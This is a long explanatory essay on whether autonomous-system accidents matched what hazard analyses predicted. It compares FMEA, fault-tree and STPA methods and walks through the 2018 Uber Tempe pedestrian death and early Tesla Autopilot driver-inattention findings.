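# Did real autonomous system failures resemble the failures safety experts predicted beforehand?

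## Hazard analyses, accident investigations and how to compare them

Before an aircraft, a chemical plant or an automated car goes into use, safety engineers carry out a hazard analysis. They list the system states that could lead to harm, look for the causes of each, estimate how bad and how likely the harm would be, and choose measures against it. Accident investigators start with harm that has already happened, such as a crash, a trading loss or an injury, and work back to its causes.

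Both practices leave written records, and for autonomous systems there are now enough of both to compare. An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person choosing each action. Examples include self-driving and driver-assistance cars, some flight-control software, trading algorithms and AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. If experts described a failure before it happened, we can ask what was done with the warning. If nobody did, the methods of prediction need improvement. This matters to AI developers because they now write threat models, which describe how an AI system could cause serious harm, and use them to decide what to test and guard against.

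### From a list of hazards to an accepted risk

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material. The wind that carries the material toward a city is part of the surroundings, and engineers can't control it. Similarly, a car that keeps its speed toward a person on the road is in a hazardous state even if the person jumps clear.

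The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment and software, gives one of the plainest public descriptions of hazard analysis. A team identifies hazards from the design, the intended use, the ways people interact with the machine, and the accident records of similar systems. It records each hazard in a tracking log and rates its severity and probability. Severity has four grades, from "catastrophic" (a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more) to "negligible." Probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable," which generally means less than one in a million, and there is a separate level for hazards that a design change has removed.

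A matrix turns the two ratings into a risk level. A catastrophic hazard is high risk if the team judges it occasional, serious if remote, and medium if improbable. The result depends heavily on the likelihood estimate, and teams have little evidence to base that estimate on when the machine is of a new kind. The standard recommends measured frequencies but allows verbal descriptions where teams have none.

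The next step covers controls, the measures meant to prevent a hazard or limit its harm. The standard ranks them from most to least effective: removing the hazard through design; design changes that make harm rarer or milder; devices that interrupt an accident in progress; warnings; and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Teams should avoid relying on the last group alone when a hazard could kill.

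That ranking applies to automated cars because a safety operator, a person employed to watch an automated test vehicle and take over when needed, is a control that relies on procedure and training. Operators are also prone to automation complacency, the decline in a person's attention while supervising a machine that usually works. An operator who has seen the car brake correctly for thousands of pedestrians has learned that watching is rarely necessary. Making the car more reliable can therefore make the operator less likely to catch its remaining faults.

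Some risk always remains, and under the military standard an official with the proper authority has to accept it before the system exposes anyone to it. The previous edition defined "residual" risk as what was left once a team had applied or exhausted every measure. According to slides published by NDIA, a US defense-industry association, the department dropped the term after a 2007 policy change required acceptance before any exposure. The timing matters because a prototype on a public road exposes people long before its controls are finished. If accident reports later reveal a new hazard, or a higher risk from a known one, the official must decide again whether to accept the risk.

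### One hazard through three methods

Engineers have three common ways to analyze a situation such as an automated car approaching a person on the road. In this example, cameras and radar feed software that identifies objects and predicts where they will go. Other software plans the car's path and controls the brakes, and a safety operator sits behind the wheel.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each component can fail and what would follow. For example, a camera fails and the software receives no image of the person, or a brake actuator sticks and the car does not slow. The analyst scores each failure for severity, probability and how hard its cause is to detect before release, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a collision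 avoidance system that warns a driver and then brakes by itself. Each score ran from 1 to 5, so the maximum risk priority number was 125. A failed switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. Faulty object detection by radar or camera, the entry closest to a failure to detect a person on the road, scored 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

The low score makes some sense while a driver is watching, since the listed effect was only that the driver gets no warning. Without a driver, the same failure can kill. But raising its severity to 5 increases the score only to 30, still far below that of the braking fault, so a team working down the list by score would reach it late.

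Sulaman and colleagues also point out a structural limit of FMEA: each line traces a single cause, so the analysis misses failures that arise from a combination of causes. It can easily miss cases in which nothing is broken, too. For example, image-recognition software that mistakes a crouching person in a rain cape for a trash bag is running exactly as built. Engineers know about this gap, and Molloy (2022) adapted established safety-analysis methods to perception systems, with prompts designed to reveal environmental effects and the particular ways machine-learned components fail.

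Fault tree analysis starts from the harmful event and works back through the combinations of faults that could produce it. For the event "car strikes person," both the car must fail to stop and the operator must fail to step in. The car fails to stop if the software misses the person, mislabels the person, predicts the wrong path, or sends a brake command that the brakes do not carry out. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) contains a fault tree with a collision at the top and an overall limit of 100 failures per billion hours. It allocates about 46 of these to perception, the largest share, with undetected and misclassified objects as the leading causes. The allocations were made to fit under the limit, so they show where the modelers expected trouble, not how often it occurs on roads.

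The tree is attractive because it lets analysts calculate the probability of an accident, but that calculation is also its weak point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car fails to respond to one person in 1,000 and the operator misses one emergency in 100. If the two failures are independent, the car hits one person in 100,000. But if the operator has become complacent and misses every second emergency, the car hits one in 2,000, fifty times as many, though the tree looks the same. Leveson and Thomas object strongly that multiplying probabilities assumes failures occur at random, which is not how software or people fail.

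Calculating a risk also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. NASA responded by moving away from such calculations and relying on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the newest of the three. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Each command can be unsafe in four ways. For "brake," the software might not brake with a person ahead, might brake hard with a truck close behind, might brake too late, or might release the brakes too soon. Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each of these could happen. For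 example, the software might classify a person crossing the road as walking along it. The car might not alert the operator when it cannot reliably identify what is ahead. The designers might also leave emergency stops to the operator, who expects the car to make them.

No component has failed in any of those scenarios, and such accidents do happen. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander. Its leg sensors produced a false signal as the legs unfolded. This was normal behavior, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 meters above the surface. An STPA diagram can also include the managers who set the test schedule and the regulator above them, whom a parts list leaves out.

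STPA has its own limitations. It doesn't estimate likelihoods, so a team can rank its scenarios by the loss at stake but not by how often to expect them. The scenario step also depends on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure, partly because new practitioners get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can check a set of scenarios for gaps. STPA's developers report that it uncovers more than the older methods, but Sulaman and colleagues got similar results from STPA and FMEA on the same braking system.

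### What the car standards ask for

Three industry standards describe how carmakers should organize this work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, outlined them in a request for public comment on a safety framework for automated driving (NHTSA, 2020).

ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic components, including software errors. A developer rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure could cause harm, and how well a human driver could control the car when the failure occurs. The combined rating determines how rigorous the design and testing must be. The controllability rating assumes a driver, so the developer of a driverless car can't lower a hazard's rating by counting on one to control the car.

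ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Low sun may dazzle a sensor, an algorithm may encounter a scene its designers never considered, or a driver may misuse a feature in a way the designers could have expected. The standard directs developers to search for such situations and for gaps in their requirements. When NHTSA described the standard, it was aimed mainly at emergency braking and other driver assistance.

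UL 4600, a standard written chiefly for self-driving vehicles, calls for a safety case. This is the developer's written argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets its stated goals and is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can be long and still persuade only its authors. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) built safety case templates for autonomous systems around defeaters, which are explicit reasons why a claim might not hold. Their examples include an analysis that omits certain hazards and a case influenced by personal bias.

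ISO 21448 first appeared in 2019 and UL 4600 in 2020, after several of the best-known crashes, which matters for judging developers fairly. Before then, a company could follow the main automotive safety standard and still have no standard procedure for the most typical failure of a self-driving car, in which every part works but the car misjudges what is in front of it.

### What investigators look for

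Investigators secure the wreckage and the data, reconstruct the sequence of events second by second, interview the people involved, and compare what happened with what the design and the rules required. How far back they trace the events depends on who employs them.

Safety boards investigate accidents to prevent future ones. The US National Transportation Safety Board determines a probable cause and issues recommendations. It cannot fine anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Because its investigators don't assign liability, they can examine how a company's management and the regulator's omissions contributed to an accident. Their reports tend to be the most informative source on what a developer had considered beforehand.

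NHTSA's defect investigators have the narrower job of determining whether a class of vehicles has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk and, if so, getting those vehicles recalled. Unlike investigators of a single accident, they compare many crashes. But once the manufacturer agrees to a remedy, they have little reason to find out why its engineers missed the problem.

After a trading failure, a financial regulator such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission usually investigates whether a firm broke a rule. Many cases end in a settlement, where the published facts are those that support the charges. Regulators sometimes write a broader account when a whole market, rather than a single firm, has malfunctioned.

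A law firm hired by the company answers its client's questions. These often concern who knew what and what employees told officials, and the firm's report may cover little of the engineering. The firm can read internal messages that outsiders would struggle to obtain, but the client decides whether to publish the findings.

A report that mentions no earlier warning is therefore weak evidence that there was none. A settlement order, for example, may leave out a warning because the lawyers did not need it to prove their case.

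### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to a car, an airliner and an AI agent:

1. Did anyone foresee the failure, and if so, in kind or in detail?
2. Who foresaw it?
3. Did the developer's own analysis contain it?
4. How severe and how likely did that analysis rate it?
5. Which control did the developer assign to it, and did the control hold?

A failure was foreseen in kind if someone named its general type before it happened, and in detail if someone described beforehand the sequence of events, or one very close to it. Foreseeing a failure in detail is much harder. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (Gleirscher, 2017) modeled an automated car with only ten causal factors, among them a sensor fault, an inattentive driver and low fuel. Together they produced 7,128 possible states and 51,984 transitions between states. Engineers can list ten factors in an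 afternoon, but nobody reads through that many transitions, and a real street involves far more than ten factors.

The second question matters because a developer has very different duties depending on whether a warning came from an outside critic or was in its own hazard log. The last three concern what the developer did with the knowledge, and a case from aviation shows why a single verdict of "foreseen" or "unforeseen" is not enough. Leveson and Thomas describe lithium-ion aircraft batteries whose manufacturer had foreseen in its own analysis that a cell might vent, and had estimated that this would happen once in 10 million flight hours. The estimate was far too low, as two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had fans and valves to carry smoke away, but the battery malfunction caused the unit that powered them to shut down.

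### Limits of the comparison

Companies keep most of their hazard analyses secret. NHTSA published a study of automated lane centering that used FMEA, STPA and the ISO 26262 procedure, but NHTSA is a regulator and had no product to protect. For commercial systems, the third, fourth and fifth questions can usually be answered only where an investigator obtained the company's documents and quoted them. A hazard missing from the public record may therefore have been analyzed in detail in a private document.

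The comparison is also subject to selection bias, because investigators study failures. When engineers foresee a hazard and control it, no accident follows and nobody writes a report, so accident files consist almost entirely of cases where foresight or control failed. The files also omit predictions that never came true. A handful of famous accidents therefore cannot provide a success rate for hazard analysis, but they can show where the process failed in each case.

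Vague predictions are also a problem, because they match too many accidents. "The perception system may fail" fits nearly every crash an automated car could have, so a log with hundreds of such entries will seem to cover everything. A prediction deserves credit in proportion to what it rules out. If it specifies the function, the situation and the consequence, it can turn out to be wrong, and an engineer can use it to decide what to fix.

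Hindsight is the hardest of these limits to notice, because it distorts the judgment of whoever makes the comparison. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. He told each of four groups that a different outcome had really happened, and told a fifth group nothing about how the war ended. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. Students who weren't told the ending put a British victory at about 34 percent, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were about 21 and 38 percent. The bias persisted when Fischhoff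 asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome.

Trying to be fair therefore gives little protection against hindsight. Anyone who invents an example today about an automated car and a person on the road knows that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, which makes the right scenarios easier to think of. It is safer to count as foresight only what someone wrote before the accident, in a document with a date, and to read it only for what its words committed the writer to at the time.

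## The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an SUV hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, well away from the nearest crosswalk. She died at the scene. The SUV was a Volvo XC90 running experimental driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and the software had been in control for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car and had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

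The crash was the first in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and the investigation was unusually thorough. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of what the car's computer registered in the final seconds. It also covers Uber's design rules, training and discipline, so we can compare what the car did with what the company already knew.

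### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other," and then predicted where the object would go. It based the prediction on the object's earlier positions and on a "goal" assigned according to its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane.

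Two design rules made Herzberg's path very hard to predict. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it assumed that they would stay where they were.

According to the NTSB log, radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds lidar detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object. At 4.2 seconds it classified her as a vehicle again, and treated her as stationary because she had no tracking history in that class. By 3.9 seconds she had a short history as a vehicle, and the software predicted that she would continue along the lane to the left of the car. Over the next second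 or so, the classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times. At 2.6 seconds it changed to "bicycle," and the software first predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the left lane.

None of these predictions put her in front of the car. A few successive positions are enough to show that someone is crossing a road, but the software kept discarding hers.

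The pedestrian was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. The software now classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle again, this time moving into the car's path. There was no longer room to steer around her, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

When the safety board released its documents, Beene and Levin (2019) reported in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018...* that the system's design had not accounted for jaywalkers. This is correct, but the rule about lost positions mattered at least as much. The software could use a person's movement alone to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, provided it classified them as a pedestrian and kept doing so, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

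Uber also designed the software to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, a delay it called action suppression. It defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 0.71 g (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object) or applying the brakes faster than a set rate. Uber said it was concerned about false alarms that would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

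After that second, the software would brake at up to 0.71 g only if doing so would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to make the crash less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Every component worked as Uber had built it.

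### How hard the car had to brake

When radar first detected Herzberg, the car was 350 feet away and traveling at 44.3 mph, or 65 feet per second. The constant deceleration needed to stop within a given distance is the speed squared divided by twice the distance. Here that is 65² ÷ 700, or about 6 feet per second squared (0.19 g), which is about how hard a driver brakes when slowing for a red light.

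The table shows the same calculation for later moments. The speeds and the first two distances come from the NTSB, and the other distances are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance left (feet) | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 350 | 0.19 g |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | 243 | 0.28 g |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | about 160 | about 0.4 g |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | about 90 | about 0.7 g |
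| 1.2 | 43.2 | about 75 | 0.8 to 0.9 g |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | about 12 | more than 4 g |

The braking needed to avoid her reached the software's 0.71 g limit about 1.5 seconds before impact, while the software's planned path still steered around her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the needed braking exceeded the limit, so the software's emergency rules applied. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. In principle, the car could still have stopped in time if it had braked fully as soon as the software detected the emergency. But braking force takes a moment to build up, so I wouldn't count on a complete stop.

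Hard braking would still have helped. At a steady 0.71 g from 1.2 seconds out, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. However, Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could increase, to 5 meters per second squared for each second. At that rate the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, so with only 1.2 seconds left it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph.

Removing the one-second pause would have achieved little unless Uber also raised the limit on how quickly the brakes could be applied. Most of the opportunity to avoid the crash was lost in the 4.4 seconds before the pause, when fairly gentle braking would have been enough but the software did not call for it.

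### The controls Uber had removed

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brake unit also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

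Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The system's stated speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going that night. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. The board concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

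Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the fall of 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made recording easier with a dashboard tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. This let the company run more cars. Beene and Levin noted that some other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

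Jonathan Barentine, who trained Uber's operators, said in Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) that "all my colleagues in learning development were very uneasy" about the change to one operator per car. He said that a company would normally let one person drive alone only with more mature software. Employees also recalled company leaders telling them to "crush miles," and by late 2017 Uber reported 84,000 miles a week. Some staff heard that the aim was to spread labor costs over more miles, but Uber told Wired that cost played no part in the decision.

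Under the US military's ranking of safety controls, Volvo's automatic braking is a stronger control than a human operator. Uber switched off the braking and relied on operators, then cut the number in each car from two to one.

### What Uber's staff knew about jaywalkers and phones

Uber taught its operators to expect jaywalkers. In the second week of training, they drove on a closed course where motorized dummies represented pedestrians, some of them crossing outside crosswalks. Operators also encountered jaywalkers on public roads, "routinely" according to one NTSB passage and "occasionally" according to another. The fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles, so Uber had plenty of opportunity to learn that people jaywalked there.

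Ten years of crash records for that stretch of road showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. But the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to four signs telling people not to cross. People probably did cross there, since cities don't usually put up such signs where nobody does.

So Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, but the software they supervised had no goal it could assign to a jaywalker. The public record does not explain the mismatch. Perhaps nobody passed the information on. Or the engineers may have known about the gap and relied on the operator to cover it, which would be consistent with their reliance on the operator in emergencies.

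Uber also knew that operators looked at their phones. It banned phone use while driving, put up posters about it and installed cameras facing the operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine. The true number of violators may be higher, because supervisors seldom checked the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation.

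One of those operators, Adam Caplinger in Pittsburgh, described his case to Wired. On his first day alone in a car, he took a photo at a red light and reported himself. The video showed him still typing on his phone after the car started moving, which he did not remember. The designer of the anti-phone poster later lost his job for taking a picture too. Both men said they would not have done it with a second person in the car.

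Vasquez had never been disciplined and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Her supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed video of her at work, according to Wired.

The same camera showed that on the night of the crash, the operator was looking down toward the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg 23 minutes later.

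### Robbie Miller's email

Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck program, gave the clearest written warning. He emailed it to the head of the self-driving unit, six other executives and company lawyers on March 13, 2018, five days before the crash. The news site The Information published the email that December.

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents" and that one had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. He described a car that drove along a sidewalk for several meters, and a near miss in which the vehicle in the next lane had to swerve to prevent a collision. He complained that senior managers did not read incident logs for days or weeks, and that some operators lacked proper vetting or training. In the email, he also urged the unit to establish "a culture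 rooted in safety," Fortune (2018) reported.

Miller described a much worse record than Uber's official one, which lists 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. But the official count covers only cars driving themselves, and Miller blamed operators as well as the technology, so he may also have been counting damage from manual driving.

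Miller asked Uber to cut the fleet by up to 85 percent, stop testing after every accident and review even minor incidents immediately. According to Wired, he also wanted a second operator back in each car, the lack of which mattered in Tempe. The published accounts of his email don't mention jaywalkers, changing classifications or delayed braking. He foresaw that a badly supervised fleet would have a serious accident, but he didn't predict how this one would happen. Uber had only five days to respond to the email before the crash, though it had known about operators' phone use and jaywalkers for much longer.

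### What the board meant by an "anticipated" risk

The NTSB found that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of its software's limitations, including the software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The board argued that people crossing midblock "should be an anticipated safety risk" for anyone testing in a city. That describes what a competent developer would expect, and doesn't establish that Uber had identified the hazard. The evidence that Uber did expect it comes from the training course and concerns jaywalkers in general. It doesn't show that anyone had noticed what would happen when a jaywalker's classification kept changing.

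The board criticized Uber for removing other protections around software the company knew was unfinished. It assumed that a prototype would misclassify objects and give false alarms, and it accepted that a short pause before braking could be technically reasonable.

Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement, calling the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place." He noted that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 percent between intersections, which makes a nighttime midblock collision an obvious scenario to test. But Landsberg was writing 20 months after the crash, and his statistics support his claim only for the general scenario, not for the discarded positions or suppressed braking.

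### Why the probable cause names the operator

The board still gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

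The case for naming Vasquez is that Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and an attentive operator could probably have handled this one. The NTSB estimated that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. If anything, this estimate is conservative. A car traveling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet at 0.92 g, so full braking a little over one second before impact would still have been enough. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. According to the streaming service's records, a television show was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the drive.

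In *Death By Uber 4*, human-factors expert Marc Green agrees with nearly all of the board's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing. He points out that the board itself, citing decades of research, described people as very poor at monitoring reliable machines. Vasquez had driven the loop 72 times without such an emergency. Green thinks nobody could have stayed attentive under those conditions, and that Uber had far more time and money to prevent the crash than she did. He suspects the board was following an old convention in accident investigation of calling the last event before an accident the "probable cause" and earlier ones "contributing factors."

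Green doesn't place all the responsibility on Uber. He argues that Herzberg had a better chance than Vasquez of avoiding the collision, and that some normal drivers watching the road would have hit her. The second claim is hard to settle. In a reenactment, a police officer spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and taking part in a visibility test.

Green's argument about attention is strong, but it doesn't fully cover watching a show, which is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander. His objection to the label "probable cause" is stronger. The term suggests the most important cause, but none of the board's six recommendations, addressed to NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle agencies and Uber, was about finding more disciplined operators.

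Prosecutors also focused on Vasquez, charging her with negligent homicide and declining to charge Uber. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame for putting her in the car alone, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually.

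### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A car's braking distance at 25 mph is less than a third of its braking distance at 45 mph.

The NTSB describes Uber's later changes to nearly everything that had gone wrong. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, but had tested this only at low speed. Within nine months, Uber had also solved the technical conflict that had justified switching off the factory braking system, by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo so that the system could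 stay on.

After the crash, Uber went back to putting two people in each car and added a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing. In the company's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber's engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle.

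Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change the state's testing rules. When the board finished its report in November 2019, other companies could still test there the way Uber had.

### The five questions

1. *Did anyone foresee the failure?* In kind, yes. Uber trained operators for jaywalkers and disciplined them for using phones. No public document from before the crash describes the sequence in detail, with changing classes erasing a person's movement and the software then waiting for an operator who was looking away.

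2. *Who foresaw it?* Mostly people inside Uber, including its trainers, the managers who enforced the phone rule and Miller. Outsiders had given more general warnings. The engineering association SAE had published guidelines in 2015 on training and overseeing operators of prototype cars, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had warned of the risks in Arizona's permissive approach, according to Wired.

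3. *Did the developer's own analysis contain it?* Nobody outside Uber can say for certain. The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. It told reporters that it did have safety policies and procedures. If its engineers wrote a hazard analysis of path prediction, the board did not quote it.

4. *How severe and how likely did that analysis rate it?* No rating is public. The design gives a hint, because the one-second pause traded slower reactions to real emergencies for fewer false ones. That trade makes sense only if real emergencies are rare or the operator can be relied on to deal with them.

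5. *Which control did the developer assign to it, and did the control hold?* Uber assigned the operator, and the control failed. The company had cameras that could have shown how well operators were watching the road, but it rarely looked at the recordings.

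## Tesla Autopilot crashes and driver inattention, 2016 to 2026

Tesla relies on its customers to watch the road, a job Uber paid its operators to do. Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, meaning it steers and controls speed while a human must watch the road continuously. When the software can't handle a situation, safety depends mostly on a driver who may not have had to intervene for half an hour.

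### What researchers knew before Autopilot

Evidence that people are bad at watching for rare events goes back to the 1940s. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more jumps.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examined industrial control rooms and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including monitoring the automation. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators' skills also fade from disuse, so they are out of practice when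 something unusual happens and they have to take over.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested part of this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while watching for failures in an automated system that looked after the engines. They caught far fewer failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. But when monitoring the engines was their only task, they did it well. Complacency seems to arise when people have both a dependable machine and something else to do, as drivers do when they use a phone with Autopilot on.

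General Motors measured the effect in cars three years before Autopilot. Its 2012 study recorded how long drivers looked away from the road while using cruise control, with and without automatic lane centering. In both modes, most looks away lasted three seconds or less, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of the first federal Autopilot investigation. Long looks away may have been slightly more frequent when the lane centering was perfect than when it was imperfect, the same direction as in the simulator experiment.

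Google learned the same thing in 2012, when it lent prototype cars to employees for freeway commutes. The employees promised to watch the road at all times and knew that a camera was recording them, but one turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone with. Google gave up on cars that need supervision and decided to build one that needs no driver. Its account is an anecdote from a company defending its own strategy, so it deserves less weight than an experiment. But Google published it in its project report for October 2015, the month Autopilot came out.

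In its 2014 research on Level 2 and Level 3 systems, NHTSA also suggested that designers tell drivers about the system's limits, monitor whether drivers are engaged, avoid confusion about which mode the car is in, and consider restricting the system on roads it was not meant for.

### What Tesla's engineers considered

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The regulator, NHTSA, ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of driver misuse it had considered and what it had done about them, the kind of internal hazard analysis that outsiders rarely see.

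NHTSA reported that Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might be distracted, misunderstand which mode the car was in, use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, fall asleep, or become incapacitated. The company had tested safeguards against such misuse and built them into the product.

The agency asked because, under US law, an unreasonable risk that results from an owner's abuse of a vehicle may count as a safety defect if the abuse is reasonably foreseeable, or "ordinary." In a 1975 case about General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels had failed when owners overloaded them, US courts rejected the broad argument that a product is safe if people use it as instructed. A warning in the manual does not rule out a defect, because manufacturers know that many owners won't read it. NHTSA drew the same conclusion for automated driving and wrote that manufacturers must design "with the inattentive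 driver in mind."

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed the case without finding a defect. It called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable." Most of the crashes it reviewed had developed in under three or four seconds, and it thought an attentive driver had the advantage in most such events. Tesla had also tightened its driver monitoring in September 2016, so that a driver who ignored the alerts could not use Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The agency judged that Tesla had addressed the unreasonable risk by evaluating driver misuse and acting on the results.

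That judgment rested largely on the fact that Tesla had thought about the problem and responded to it. The report describes the alerts in detail but includes no test of whether they kept drivers watching the road.

### Why steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention

Autopilot checked driver attention mainly by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Power steering systems already measure this force, so the check needed little extra hardware. A hand resting on the rim pulls it slightly to one side, and the software treated this pull as a sign that the driver was engaged. Using the turn signal or changing the set speed also counted as engagement.

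A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. A driver can rest one hand on the wheel and read messages on a phone held in the other. Some owners attached weights to the wheel to pass the check, and in 2018 NHTSA told the seller of one such device to stop selling it. The check can also warn a driver who is watching the road, because two hands resting evenly on the wheel may apply no measurable torque.

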